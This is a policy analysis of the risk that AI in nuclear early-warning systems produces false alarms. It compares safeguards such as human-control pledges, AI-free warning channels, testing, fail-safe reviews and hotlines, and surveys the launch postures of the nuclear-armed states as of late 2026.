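Safeguards on AI could prevent many errors, but none protects against a false missile warning as reliably as waiting to see whether anything explodes. Most also don't address faults that predate modern AI, such as those behind the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so even perfect control of AI would only return the risk to its earlier level. But some safeguards can catch a false report that an enemy is preparing to attack, which ending launch on warning cannot do.

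### What governments have promised about human control

The most popular safeguard is a rule that a person must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised this in some form (Higgins, 2025, *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*), though their promises differ in scope.

| Commitment | What people must control | Form |
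|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement to a treaty conference |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A line in the US account of their meeting |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | The steps that carry out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in a law |
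| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | AI in general | A line in China's account of their meeting |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Major military actions | A US official's description |

Only the 2022 statement, which the three governments made for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, clearly extends to nuclear warning. It covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. An officer who looked over an AI assessment before passing it on would presumably satisfy the statement.

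The 2024 promise by President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, is narrower. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the US text quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Software could write the entire warning behind that decision without breaking the promise.

The American law, Section 1638, concerns a later step, when the president's decisions on nuclear weapons are carried out. According to a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, it says that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" at that step. Launch crews who turned their keys after a mistaken order would still meet this requirement.

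China and the United States described their September 2026 summit differently. China's account said that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no pledge on human control. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, using its preferred term, "super intelligence". Lonergan notes that neither has any means of enforcement or verification.

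The public account of the November understanding comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it in a television interview the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. He described its scope in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include judging a warning. He later said only that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

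Governments also have not said which actions "human control" covers, though they broadly agree on the need for it, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. One government may mean a person in the loop, and another a person on the loop.

None of these commitments limits how often a warning can be wrong or guarantees a leader time to check it. Suppose an AI model misreads both the satellite and the radar data, the officers on duty accept its report, and the president orders a launch eight minutes later. The launch would not violate any of the commitments, because people made every decision. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would also have met them.

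The promises are worth having because they rule out a machine launching missiles by itself, but a person launching them because of a false alarm is a different danger.

### What a person's approval is worth

Critics of these promises argue that human approval is a formality when a person has only a few minutes and sees only what the AI tool displays. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions how meaningful control could be if leaders depend on AI assessments or need AI to keep up. On this view, a promise of human control does little unless the person also has enough time to decide.

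The argument is right that a president without other evidence cannot tell a false alarm from a real attack. If presidents rejected half of all AI warnings at random, they would reject half of the real ones too. A president who rejected every AI warning would in effect have given up launch on warning.

But calling the human decision a "formality" goes too far. Petrov had only minutes, and he rejected his computer's report partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense. People can also hesitate to kill millions, while software launches if its conditions are met. This reluctance makes a mistaken launch less likely even when nobody can find the error, though it is less dependable in a crisis.

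Human approval becomes a real check when the person has independent evidence against the alarm, and more time helps mainly by letting that evidence arrive. The officers of June 1980 already had such evidence, so they needed only two or three minutes.

The same distinction came up at a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists in February 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), presenters worried more about AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people could check without time pressure.

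### Keeping AI out of warnings

A stricter rule would ban AI from detecting and assessing attacks, which would prevent the errors described earlier. The United States could adopt one more easily now than later. Workshop participants said that much of the American command system is too old to run modern AI, which leaves time to decide where to allow it.

The first difficulty is deciding what to ban. Rule-based AI already combines data from several command centres for tactical warning, so a ban on all AI would remove software that officers rely on. A ban on machine learning and chatbots would be more practical, but it would also have to cover their use in the intelligence reports that shape how officers interpret an alarm. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, came from outside the nuclear warning system.

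A ban would also give up AI's ability to recognise harmless events, and countries could not check that others were obeying it. Workshop participants worried that governments would assume a rival had connected automated launches to its warning system.

A more promising compromise is to keep one warning channel free of AI. For example, a machine-learning system could analyze the satellite data while officers assessed the radar data using older software. An alarm would count as confirmed only if both channels indicated an attack.

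The next table extends the earlier example, in which agreement between two independent sensors meant a 91 per cent chance that an attack was real. It assumes that the AI-free channel still gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless events, that both channels still detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that their errors are independent.

| False-alarm rate of the AI channel | Chance that an alarm from both channels is real |
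|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

An AI-free channel therefore limits the damage from moderately bad software and keeps most of the benefit of good software, but it cannot make a system safe if the AI constantly raises alarms.

The two channels have to stay separate all the way to the people judging the alarm. If one AI tool summarised both for the president, the benefit would disappear. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI against independent sources and that warning systems keep working without AI. Officers would then need to practise reading the raw data, since people lose skills they leave to machines.

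Higgins also suggests using several AI models trained on different data. This is weaker protection, because the models could all learn from simulations built on the same mistaken assumptions.

The main weakness of an AI-free channel is that it may report too late. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave the president no time to wait for radar, and under launch on warning, the pressure to act on the AI channel alone would be strongest in that case. Requiring both channels to agree also roughly doubles the share of real attacks that the system fails to confirm, from 1 to 2 per cent. A government that expects to lose its missiles may find that unacceptable, but one that plans to wait for explosions before retaliating can tolerate it much more easily.

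### Testing standards and error limits

Another option is to allow AI in the warning system only after it passes strict tests. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes measuring how often a model produces false content, attacking it as a hostile government might, and testing it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test matters because software that works well alone may still lead an exhausted officer to accept a bad warning.

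The memo also recommends adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the council that oversees the US nuclear arsenal. Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or measurements for deciding whether a proposed use of AI in nuclear command was acceptable.

Testers can find common errors but have trouble proving that dangerous ones are rare. If software handles *n* harmless events without a false alarm, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm. NORAD held about 2,200 routine and possible-threat conferences in the first half of 1980, so at that pace the test would take about eight months.

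A single model that made the same errors in both sensor feeds would need an error rate of about one in a million to match two independent sensors. Showing this would take 3 million events, or almost 700 years at the 1980 pace. Engineers could test faster by replaying recordings or counting smaller events. But recordings contain only the kinds of fault that have already happened, and a software update could introduce new errors and make the old results unreliable.

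Launch on warning also makes the standard much stricter. In the model used earlier, if errors take ten minutes on average to diagnose, a leader with ten minutes to decide still faces an unresolved alarm 37 per cent of the time. If the leader launches in one out of ten such cases, keeping the chance of a mistaken launch below one in 10,000 a year would require no more than one serious false alarm every 370 years, whereas the United States had four in 18 months.

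Testing remains valuable under any posture and is one of the few ways to find out whether a tool exaggerates an enemy's preparations, although testers would have to agree on what the enemy was really planning in each case.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review covers the whole nuclear system rather than one piece of software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The US Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take AI into account.

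It argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers and policymakers do not understand advanced AI.

Reviewers are most likely to find flaws in how the parts fit together. Before June 1980, an outsider could have asked why NORAD tested its lines with messages in the same format as a real attack warning. Today, reviewers could ask whether one AI tool would handle both missile warnings and reports of nuclear explosions. They could also check whether AI-written intelligence reaches the officers who judge an alarm.

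A review can catch only the faults that reviewers think to look for. NORAD's repairs after one false alarm, for example, did not prevent the next. AI software may also change many times between reviews, and a government can keep the findings secret or ignore them. A review could still lead to a slower launch posture if the reviewers concluded that the deadline was the greatest danger.

### Notifications, shared data and hotlines

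Governments can also help one another recognise false alarms. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile, including in a test. Such notices help governments interpret real launches, like the Soviet training launch that caused an American alarm in March 1980. Norway's notice failed in 1995 because it apparently never reached the radar operators. Launch notices do not help directly if AI reports missiles that nobody has launched.

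Sharing warning data would help more. If Russia's software reported missiles rising from American silos, Russian officers could see whether American sensors had detected anything. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but it never opened. An attacker could also send false data, so officers would trust the shared data less as relations worsened.

A hotline has the same problem. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a reported attack is real, and the other government denies it over the hotline. An innocent government would certainly deny it, but an attacker would also do so nine times out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the denial lowers the chance of an attack only to 47 per cent.

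Hotlines are better for explaining something that really happened. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government with minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A quick admission over the hotline that the software had malfunctioned could be believable, because it would include details the other side could check.

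The US–China channel for AI incidents might carry such a message, and the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement gave few details. A channel also works only if someone with authority answers in time. The United States, China and Russia then promised a wider dialogue on nuclear risks in November but set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

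### The safeguards compared

The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | False AI report of missiles in flight | False AI report of an enemy's preparations | Faults that do not involve AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must decide | Weak without independent evidence | Moderate, since there is more time to check | Already in place |
| No AI in warning or assessment | Strong | Strong only if the ban covers intelligence reports | None |
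| One AI-free channel | Strong if its data arrives in time | Moderate if separate analysts read the original evidence | Moderate |
| Testing and error limits | Moderate, for familiar errors | Weak to moderate | None, unless the tests cover other equipment |
| Fail-safe reviews | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Notices, shared data and hotlines | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Waiting for explosions | Very strong if leaders wait | None | Very strong for false missile warnings |

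A government that refuses to change its posture would probably gain most from an AI-free channel, because it works even if no one has predicted how the AI will fail. Even a government that gives up launch on warning needs safeguards, mainly against false strategic warnings.

### Do short deadlines create the demand for AI?

A country's launch posture may also affect how much AI it adds to its warning system. Software that saves two minutes looks valuable to a president who has only minutes to decide, but it would be much less useful to one who planned to wait for explosions. Higgins writes that extra time is especially important to a country that may launch on warning and could have less than 20 minutes to decide. Participants in the 2025 workshop also discussed longer decision time as a key aim of adding AI.

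AI might not give leaders more time to decide. Some participants feared it would leave them with less, because fast analysis would encourage fast decisions. These participants also pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways, possibly with less risk. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends comparing AI with alternatives, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it. Ending launch on warning is an obvious alternative to consider.

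Ending launch on warning probably would not reduce the demand for AI by much. Armed forces want AI for accuracy as well as speed. Su and colleagues describe how the fear of missing a stealthy attack can drive wider and faster adoption of AI, and that fear does not depend on a plan to launch missiles within minutes. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave other reasons for wanting AI, including closer links between nuclear and conventional operations and faster data-sharing with allies.

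A country that plans to wait also needs to survive the attack. It would still want fast warning to move its leaders to safety, get its bombers into the air and send mobile missiles out of their garages. Afterwards, it would have to find out what had been hit and send orders through damaged communications. Workshop participants thought AI could help verify messages and eventually keep forces working where communications had failed.

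The Soviet plan to wait for explosions before launching is a cautionary example, because it came with a reserve command post that could order a launch without the leadership. Leaders had less need to decide quickly, but the plan relied more on a system that could work after they were dead. A modern government that feared losing its leaders in an attack might want to use AI in such a system.

AI can also encourage launch on warning. Su and colleagues warn that a country afraid of falling behind in AI, or of losing its ability to retaliate, might adopt launch on warning to protect its deterrent. AI would then help create the short decision time that makes fast AI attractive.

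Ending launch on warning would weaken the case for AI whose main purpose is to get a warning to the president a few minutes sooner. It would have little effect on other uses of AI, but would let a government set stricter standards for them. Officers could wait for a report from the AI-free channel, ask a second team to examine the data, or switch off a tool that was behaving strangely, all without losing their chance to retaliate.

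## Where do the nuclear powers stand?

As of December 2026, the United States and Russia each keep hundreds of warheads ready to launch within minutes and retain the option of launching on warning. China held its missiles at low readiness for decades but is now building and rehearsing what it would need to launch on warning. Most other governments have voted at the United Nations for lower readiness and for human control of nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia have voted against both.

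| Country | What it keeps ready | Position on launching on warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 silo missiles and four or five submarines | Keeps the option but says it does not rely on it |
| Russia | Most land-based missiles and probably a submarine or two | Lists reliable data on a missile attack among its conditions for nuclear use |
| China | More than 100 loaded silos, with an unknown number of warheads | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but practises launching before impact |
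| Britain | One submarine at sea, at several days' notice | Relies on surviving an attack |
| France | At least one submarine at sea | Relies on surviving an attack |
| India | Probably little, though this may be changing | Promises to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, with an exception for chemical and biological weapons |
| Pakistan | Probably little | No published policy |
| Israel | Unknown | Does not admit having nuclear weapons |
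| North Korea | Unknown | Its law allows nuclear use if it judges an attack to be imminent |

### Counting the warheads on alert

No government publishes the number of warheads it has on alert, so researchers estimate it. They count missiles using satellite images, official statements and old treaty data, then estimate how many warheads each missile carries and what share of the missiles is on duty.

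The United States has roughly 760 to 850 warheads on alert, based on figures from the 2026 survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. Its 400 silo missiles carry one warhead each. Four or five submarines on full alert carry about 90 each, which adds 360 to 450.

The number of Russian warheads ready to fire is harder to estimate. The same researchers count about 1,600 warheads on Russia's land-based and submarine missiles, with about 700 on submarines and 900 on land. Nearly all the land-based missiles are probably on duty, except those under maintenance. Russia has about a dozen missile submarines, or roughly 60 warheads per submarine, so one or two submarines ready to fire would bring the total to about 1,000.

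The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at around 2,100 warheads on alert in early 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. The sums above come to somewhat less. Counting two more submarines as ready on each side would close most of the gap, which shows how much these estimates depend on how many submarines are judged ready.

Kristensen and McKinzie's figures for 2012 were 921 American and 893 Russian warheads on alert. Allowing for differences in method, the numbers have changed little in 14 years.

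The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) lists about 1,800 "promptly deliverable" US warheads. That is more than twice the number that could launch within minutes, because it includes weapons for bombers and tactical aircraft, which are not on alert.

### The United States

In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for further ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, while keeping the ability to do it. The reasoning was that a surprise attack meant to disarm the United States had become very unlikely. The instruction seems to have had little effect on training, since Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still pushed the president towards a launch. The Biden administration said in its 2022 review that the United States did not rely on launch under attack, and in 2024 the Pentagon updated its guidance for using nuclear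 weapons.

The Trump administration has chosen a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, leads it with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command. On 5 August 2026 they previewed its results at a conference near Omaha. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear war. That probably means more types of tactical weapon.

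The previews included no change to alert levels or to launch under attack. Colby and Correll said declaratory policy, what the United States says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons, would stay the same. So the 2022 position on launch under attack presumably stands until the Pentagon publishes a different one.

The review could still affect launch on warning indirectly. NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The Arms Control Association argues that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. It also gives the United States a reason to launch quickly, because a warhead aimed at a Russian silo is useless once the missile has left. Dropping the requirement would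 weaken the reasons for both sides to launch quickly.

How much it would help depends on what rivals believe. They can't inspect a planning requirement, and the American missiles could still hit their silos. Colby's public remarks may matter more. He said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). That comes close to accepting that China could always retaliate, which American governments have traditionally refused to do. A Chinese leader who believed him would have less reason to launch on a warning.

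Other plans go in the opposite direction. The Navy wants to field a nuclear-armed cruise missile on its ships or submarines by 2032. It already fires conventional cruise missiles, and neither a radar nor an AI tool analyzing radar data could distinguish the two in flight. Congress has also funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles. An average of two warheads per missile would raise the number of American warheads on alert to between 1,160 and 1,250 and make each silo a more valuable target.

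### Russia

Russia's current doctrine dates from November 2024. One condition under which Russia might use nuclear weapons is the arrival of "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. This condition, which first appeared in the 2020 version, permits a launch on warning but does not require one. The doctrine does not specify what makes data reliable. For example, it has no published rule that two kinds of sensor must agree or that a person must check a computer's assessment.

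In December 2022 President Vladimir Putin went further, saying publicly that once Russia's warning system reported a missile attack, hundreds of Russian missiles would take off and nobody could stop them. His statement is evidence against Podvig's view that Russia would still wait for nuclear explosions before launching. But it reveals little about the orders officers would receive, because a leader who wants to deter an attack has reason to make this threat whatever the real procedure is. Outsiders can't settle the question, and American planners have to allow for both possibilities.

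The 2024 doctrine also added that Russia may consider nuclear use if it has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross its border. Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones into Russia for years, so Russian officers have to distinguish routine raids from more serious attacks. Software that sorts radar tracks would help, but it could mistakenly overstate a raid's size or misidentify its origin.

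Waiting for explosions protects less well against this kind of error. If a warning system reports missiles that don't exist, the absence of explosions reveals the mistake, but drones may be real and cause real explosions. Officers would then have to establish that the weapons were conventional and that nothing worse was coming. But drones and cruise missiles are slow, and losing a few buildings to them puts less pressure on a leader than hundreds of warheads heading for the silos.

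The war has also damaged Russia's early-warning system. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A country that loses radar coverage has to rely more on its satellites and is less able to check one kind of sensor against the other.

### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it backed this up by keeping its warheads stored separately from its missiles. Its leaders accepted that an attack might destroy much of their small force, and relied on the attacker's fear that some weapons would survive.

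China's term for launch on warning is "early warning counterstrike". A 2013 strategy textbook by China's Academy of Military Science described it as an option, and the government's 2015 defence white paper called for better early warning and faster reaction.

Most of the evidence that China is putting the idea into practice comes from the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress. The December 2025 edition makes several claims:

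- China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have about 320 silos in all.
- Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes.
- Large ground radars can probably confirm what the satellites report.
- In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to do in an early warning counterstrike.

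The Pentagon has an interest in describing China as a growing threat, but anyone can see the silos in commercial satellite images. Solid-fuelled missiles need no fuelling before launch, so they suit a quick launch far better than China's older liquid-fuelled ones did. But the silos could also protect the force even if China doesn't launch on warning, because an attacker would have to aim at all of them even if only some held missiles. Satellites also can't show whether a loaded missile has its warhead attached. There is therefore strong evidence that China wants the ability to launch on warning, but weaker evidence that it keeps missiles ready to do so every day.

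If China's assessment, briefing and launch took as long as the American steps in the earlier timetable, its leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide if an ICBM were approaching and almost none if the missile came from a nearby submarine. They would also depend on a new warning system, as Petrov did, and their officers have had little time to learn how it fails. If China adds machine learning now, those officers will have to learn two unfamiliar systems at once.

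Chinese officials can argue that a launch on warning respects their promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning is false, China would unknowingly break that promise. Low readiness used to make that mistake almost impossible, and by adopting launch on warning China would give up this protection just as AI is entering warning systems.

### The other six

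Britain and France keep their long-range missiles on hidden submarines, which do not need to launch before an attack arrives. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) notes that France plans to enlarge its arsenal, but more warheads on these submarines would not by themselves create pressure to launch them before they could be destroyed.

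India and Pakistan probably keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles. This may be the most important protection they have, because a missile fired across their border could land within minutes, leaving hardly any time to check a warning. India is weakening this protection by moving to missiles sealed in canisters and to submarine patrols, which make it practical to keep warheads attached in peacetime.

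AI played a part in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. It also reports that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent. If that figure applied to every strike, about one in 17 would be wrong, and a mistaken strike could hit a base that also housed nuclear weapons.

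Israel publishes nothing about its readiness. North Korea is the most worrying of the six. Its 2022 law allows a nuclear strike when the leadership judges that an attack is approaching, so a false strategic warning would be enough to permit one. The law also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. It is unknown how North Korea would carry this out, but a false report that its leaders were under attack could be as dangerous as a false report of incoming missiles.

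### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first adopted a resolution on decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons in 2007, by 139 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it. By 2012 support had grown to 164 votes, but Russia had joined the opponents. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United States and Russia, which have nearly all the world's alert warheads, were both opposed, so the growing support did not lead to any missiles being taken off alert.

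A newer resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, quoted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that human control and oversight "is maintained over command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". This is broader than the promise by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use the weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the United States and Russia among the opponents. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

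The United States voted against the resolution even though it had made a similarly broad promise in 2022. The vote did not cancel that promise, but it suggests that the government is more willing to state its own policy than to let other countries define it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

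In November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about using weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). On 3 December, the UN General Assembly adopted Japan's broader resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択*, 2026).

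### The two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to negotiate on disarmament. At its review conferences in 2000 and 2010, all members, including those five, agreed on language about reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons. The 2000 text called for "concrete agreed measures", but the five have never negotiated any. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement.

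Members met again in the spring of 2026. In its statement for the conference, the Arms Control Association urged governments to reaffirm the commitments of 2000 and 2010 and pointed out that the five were not actively negotiating disarmament. Six months later, Mariami Khotcholava of the UN's disarmament research institute still saw divisions over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026). That November, the United States, China and Russia promised a wider dialogue on nuclear risks. It could cover readiness, but the three governments have announced no agenda.

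The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of all weapons. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, they warned about AI in "early warning systems", command and communications.

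All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said it had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a broader French compensation law. Both measures concern the victims of past tests, so they are not evidence that the conference can change how quickly missiles launch.

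### What the end of New START changed

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The treaty never required the United States or Russia to take missiles off alert. Its value for de-alerting was in its verification measures. These stopped working in practice when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's expiry removed the legal basis for restoring them.

This loss most affects proposals to store warheads apart from missiles, because only inspectors can confirm that a missile has no warhead. Satellites can't see under a closed silo lid. The treaty also barred each country from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites or hiding weapons from them, so even checks that satellites can make, such as looking for rocks piled on silo lids, now have less legal protection.

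Uncertainty about warhead numbers is another difficulty. Russian planners could once rely on inspections to confirm that each Minuteman carried one warhead, but now they have to allow for an average of two, or 800 warheads in the silos instead of 400. If they assume the worst, they will expect fewer of their own weapons to survive an attack, which strengthens the case for launching on warning.

The 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches is separate from New START and did not end with it. The end of New START also makes little difference to verifying safety switches or changes to war plans, since its inspectors had no procedure for checking either.

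### What a country could do alone

A country can take the steps that would most directly protect it from its own false alarms without anyone else's consent. In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev took large nuclear forces off alert without a treaty. A country needs an agreement if it wants proof of what its rival has done.

| Step | Could one country act alone? | Main obstacle |
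|---|---|---|
| Removing launch on warning from war plans | Yes | A leader could reverse it during an alarm |
| Opening the safety switches in American silos | Yes | Congress |
| Leaving Chinese warheads off the silo missiles | Yes | Fear of an American first strike |
| Keeping one warning channel free of AI | Yes | Cost, and the temptation of faster software |
| Keeping one warhead on each American silo missile | Yes | Pressure to match the Russian and Chinese arsenals |
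| Confirming that warheads are in storage | No | No inspections since New START |
| Keeping submarines out of range | Yes, but the rival could not check | The submarines would have to reveal something about their positions |
| Sharing warning data | No | Distrust, which is greatest in a crisis |
| Banning AI from every country's warning system | No | Nobody can inspect a rival's software |

Domestic politics can make even unilateral action difficult. For years, Congress has used the annual defence law to bar the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of the ICBMs or cut their number below 400. A president who ordered the safety switches opened would therefore need Congress to change its position, or would have to argue that the commander-in-chief can give the order regardless. The ban concerns the missiles' readiness, so it would probably not stop a president from changing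 the war plans, which makes that weaker measure easier to adopt.

China may have the best opportunity to act alone, because it is still developing launch on warning and does not have to persuade officers to give up a practice they have followed for 50 years. It could finish its satellites and radars, use them to protect its leaders and disperse its mobile missiles, and still plan to retaliate only after an attack had landed. It would then lose some silo missiles in a real attack. Whether its leaders accept that loss will depend partly on how many American warheads they expect to face and whether they believe Colby's remark about neither side dominating.

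Nazir and Imtiaz also recommend "default-to-delay", in which engineers would design command systems to slow down automatically when the data look abnormal, instead of speeding up the alert. Any country could adopt this rule for its own software. But under launch on warning, a delay uses up the leader's decision time while the reported missiles approach, so commanders would be tempted to switch the rule off. A country that had already decided not to launch on warning could leave it on.
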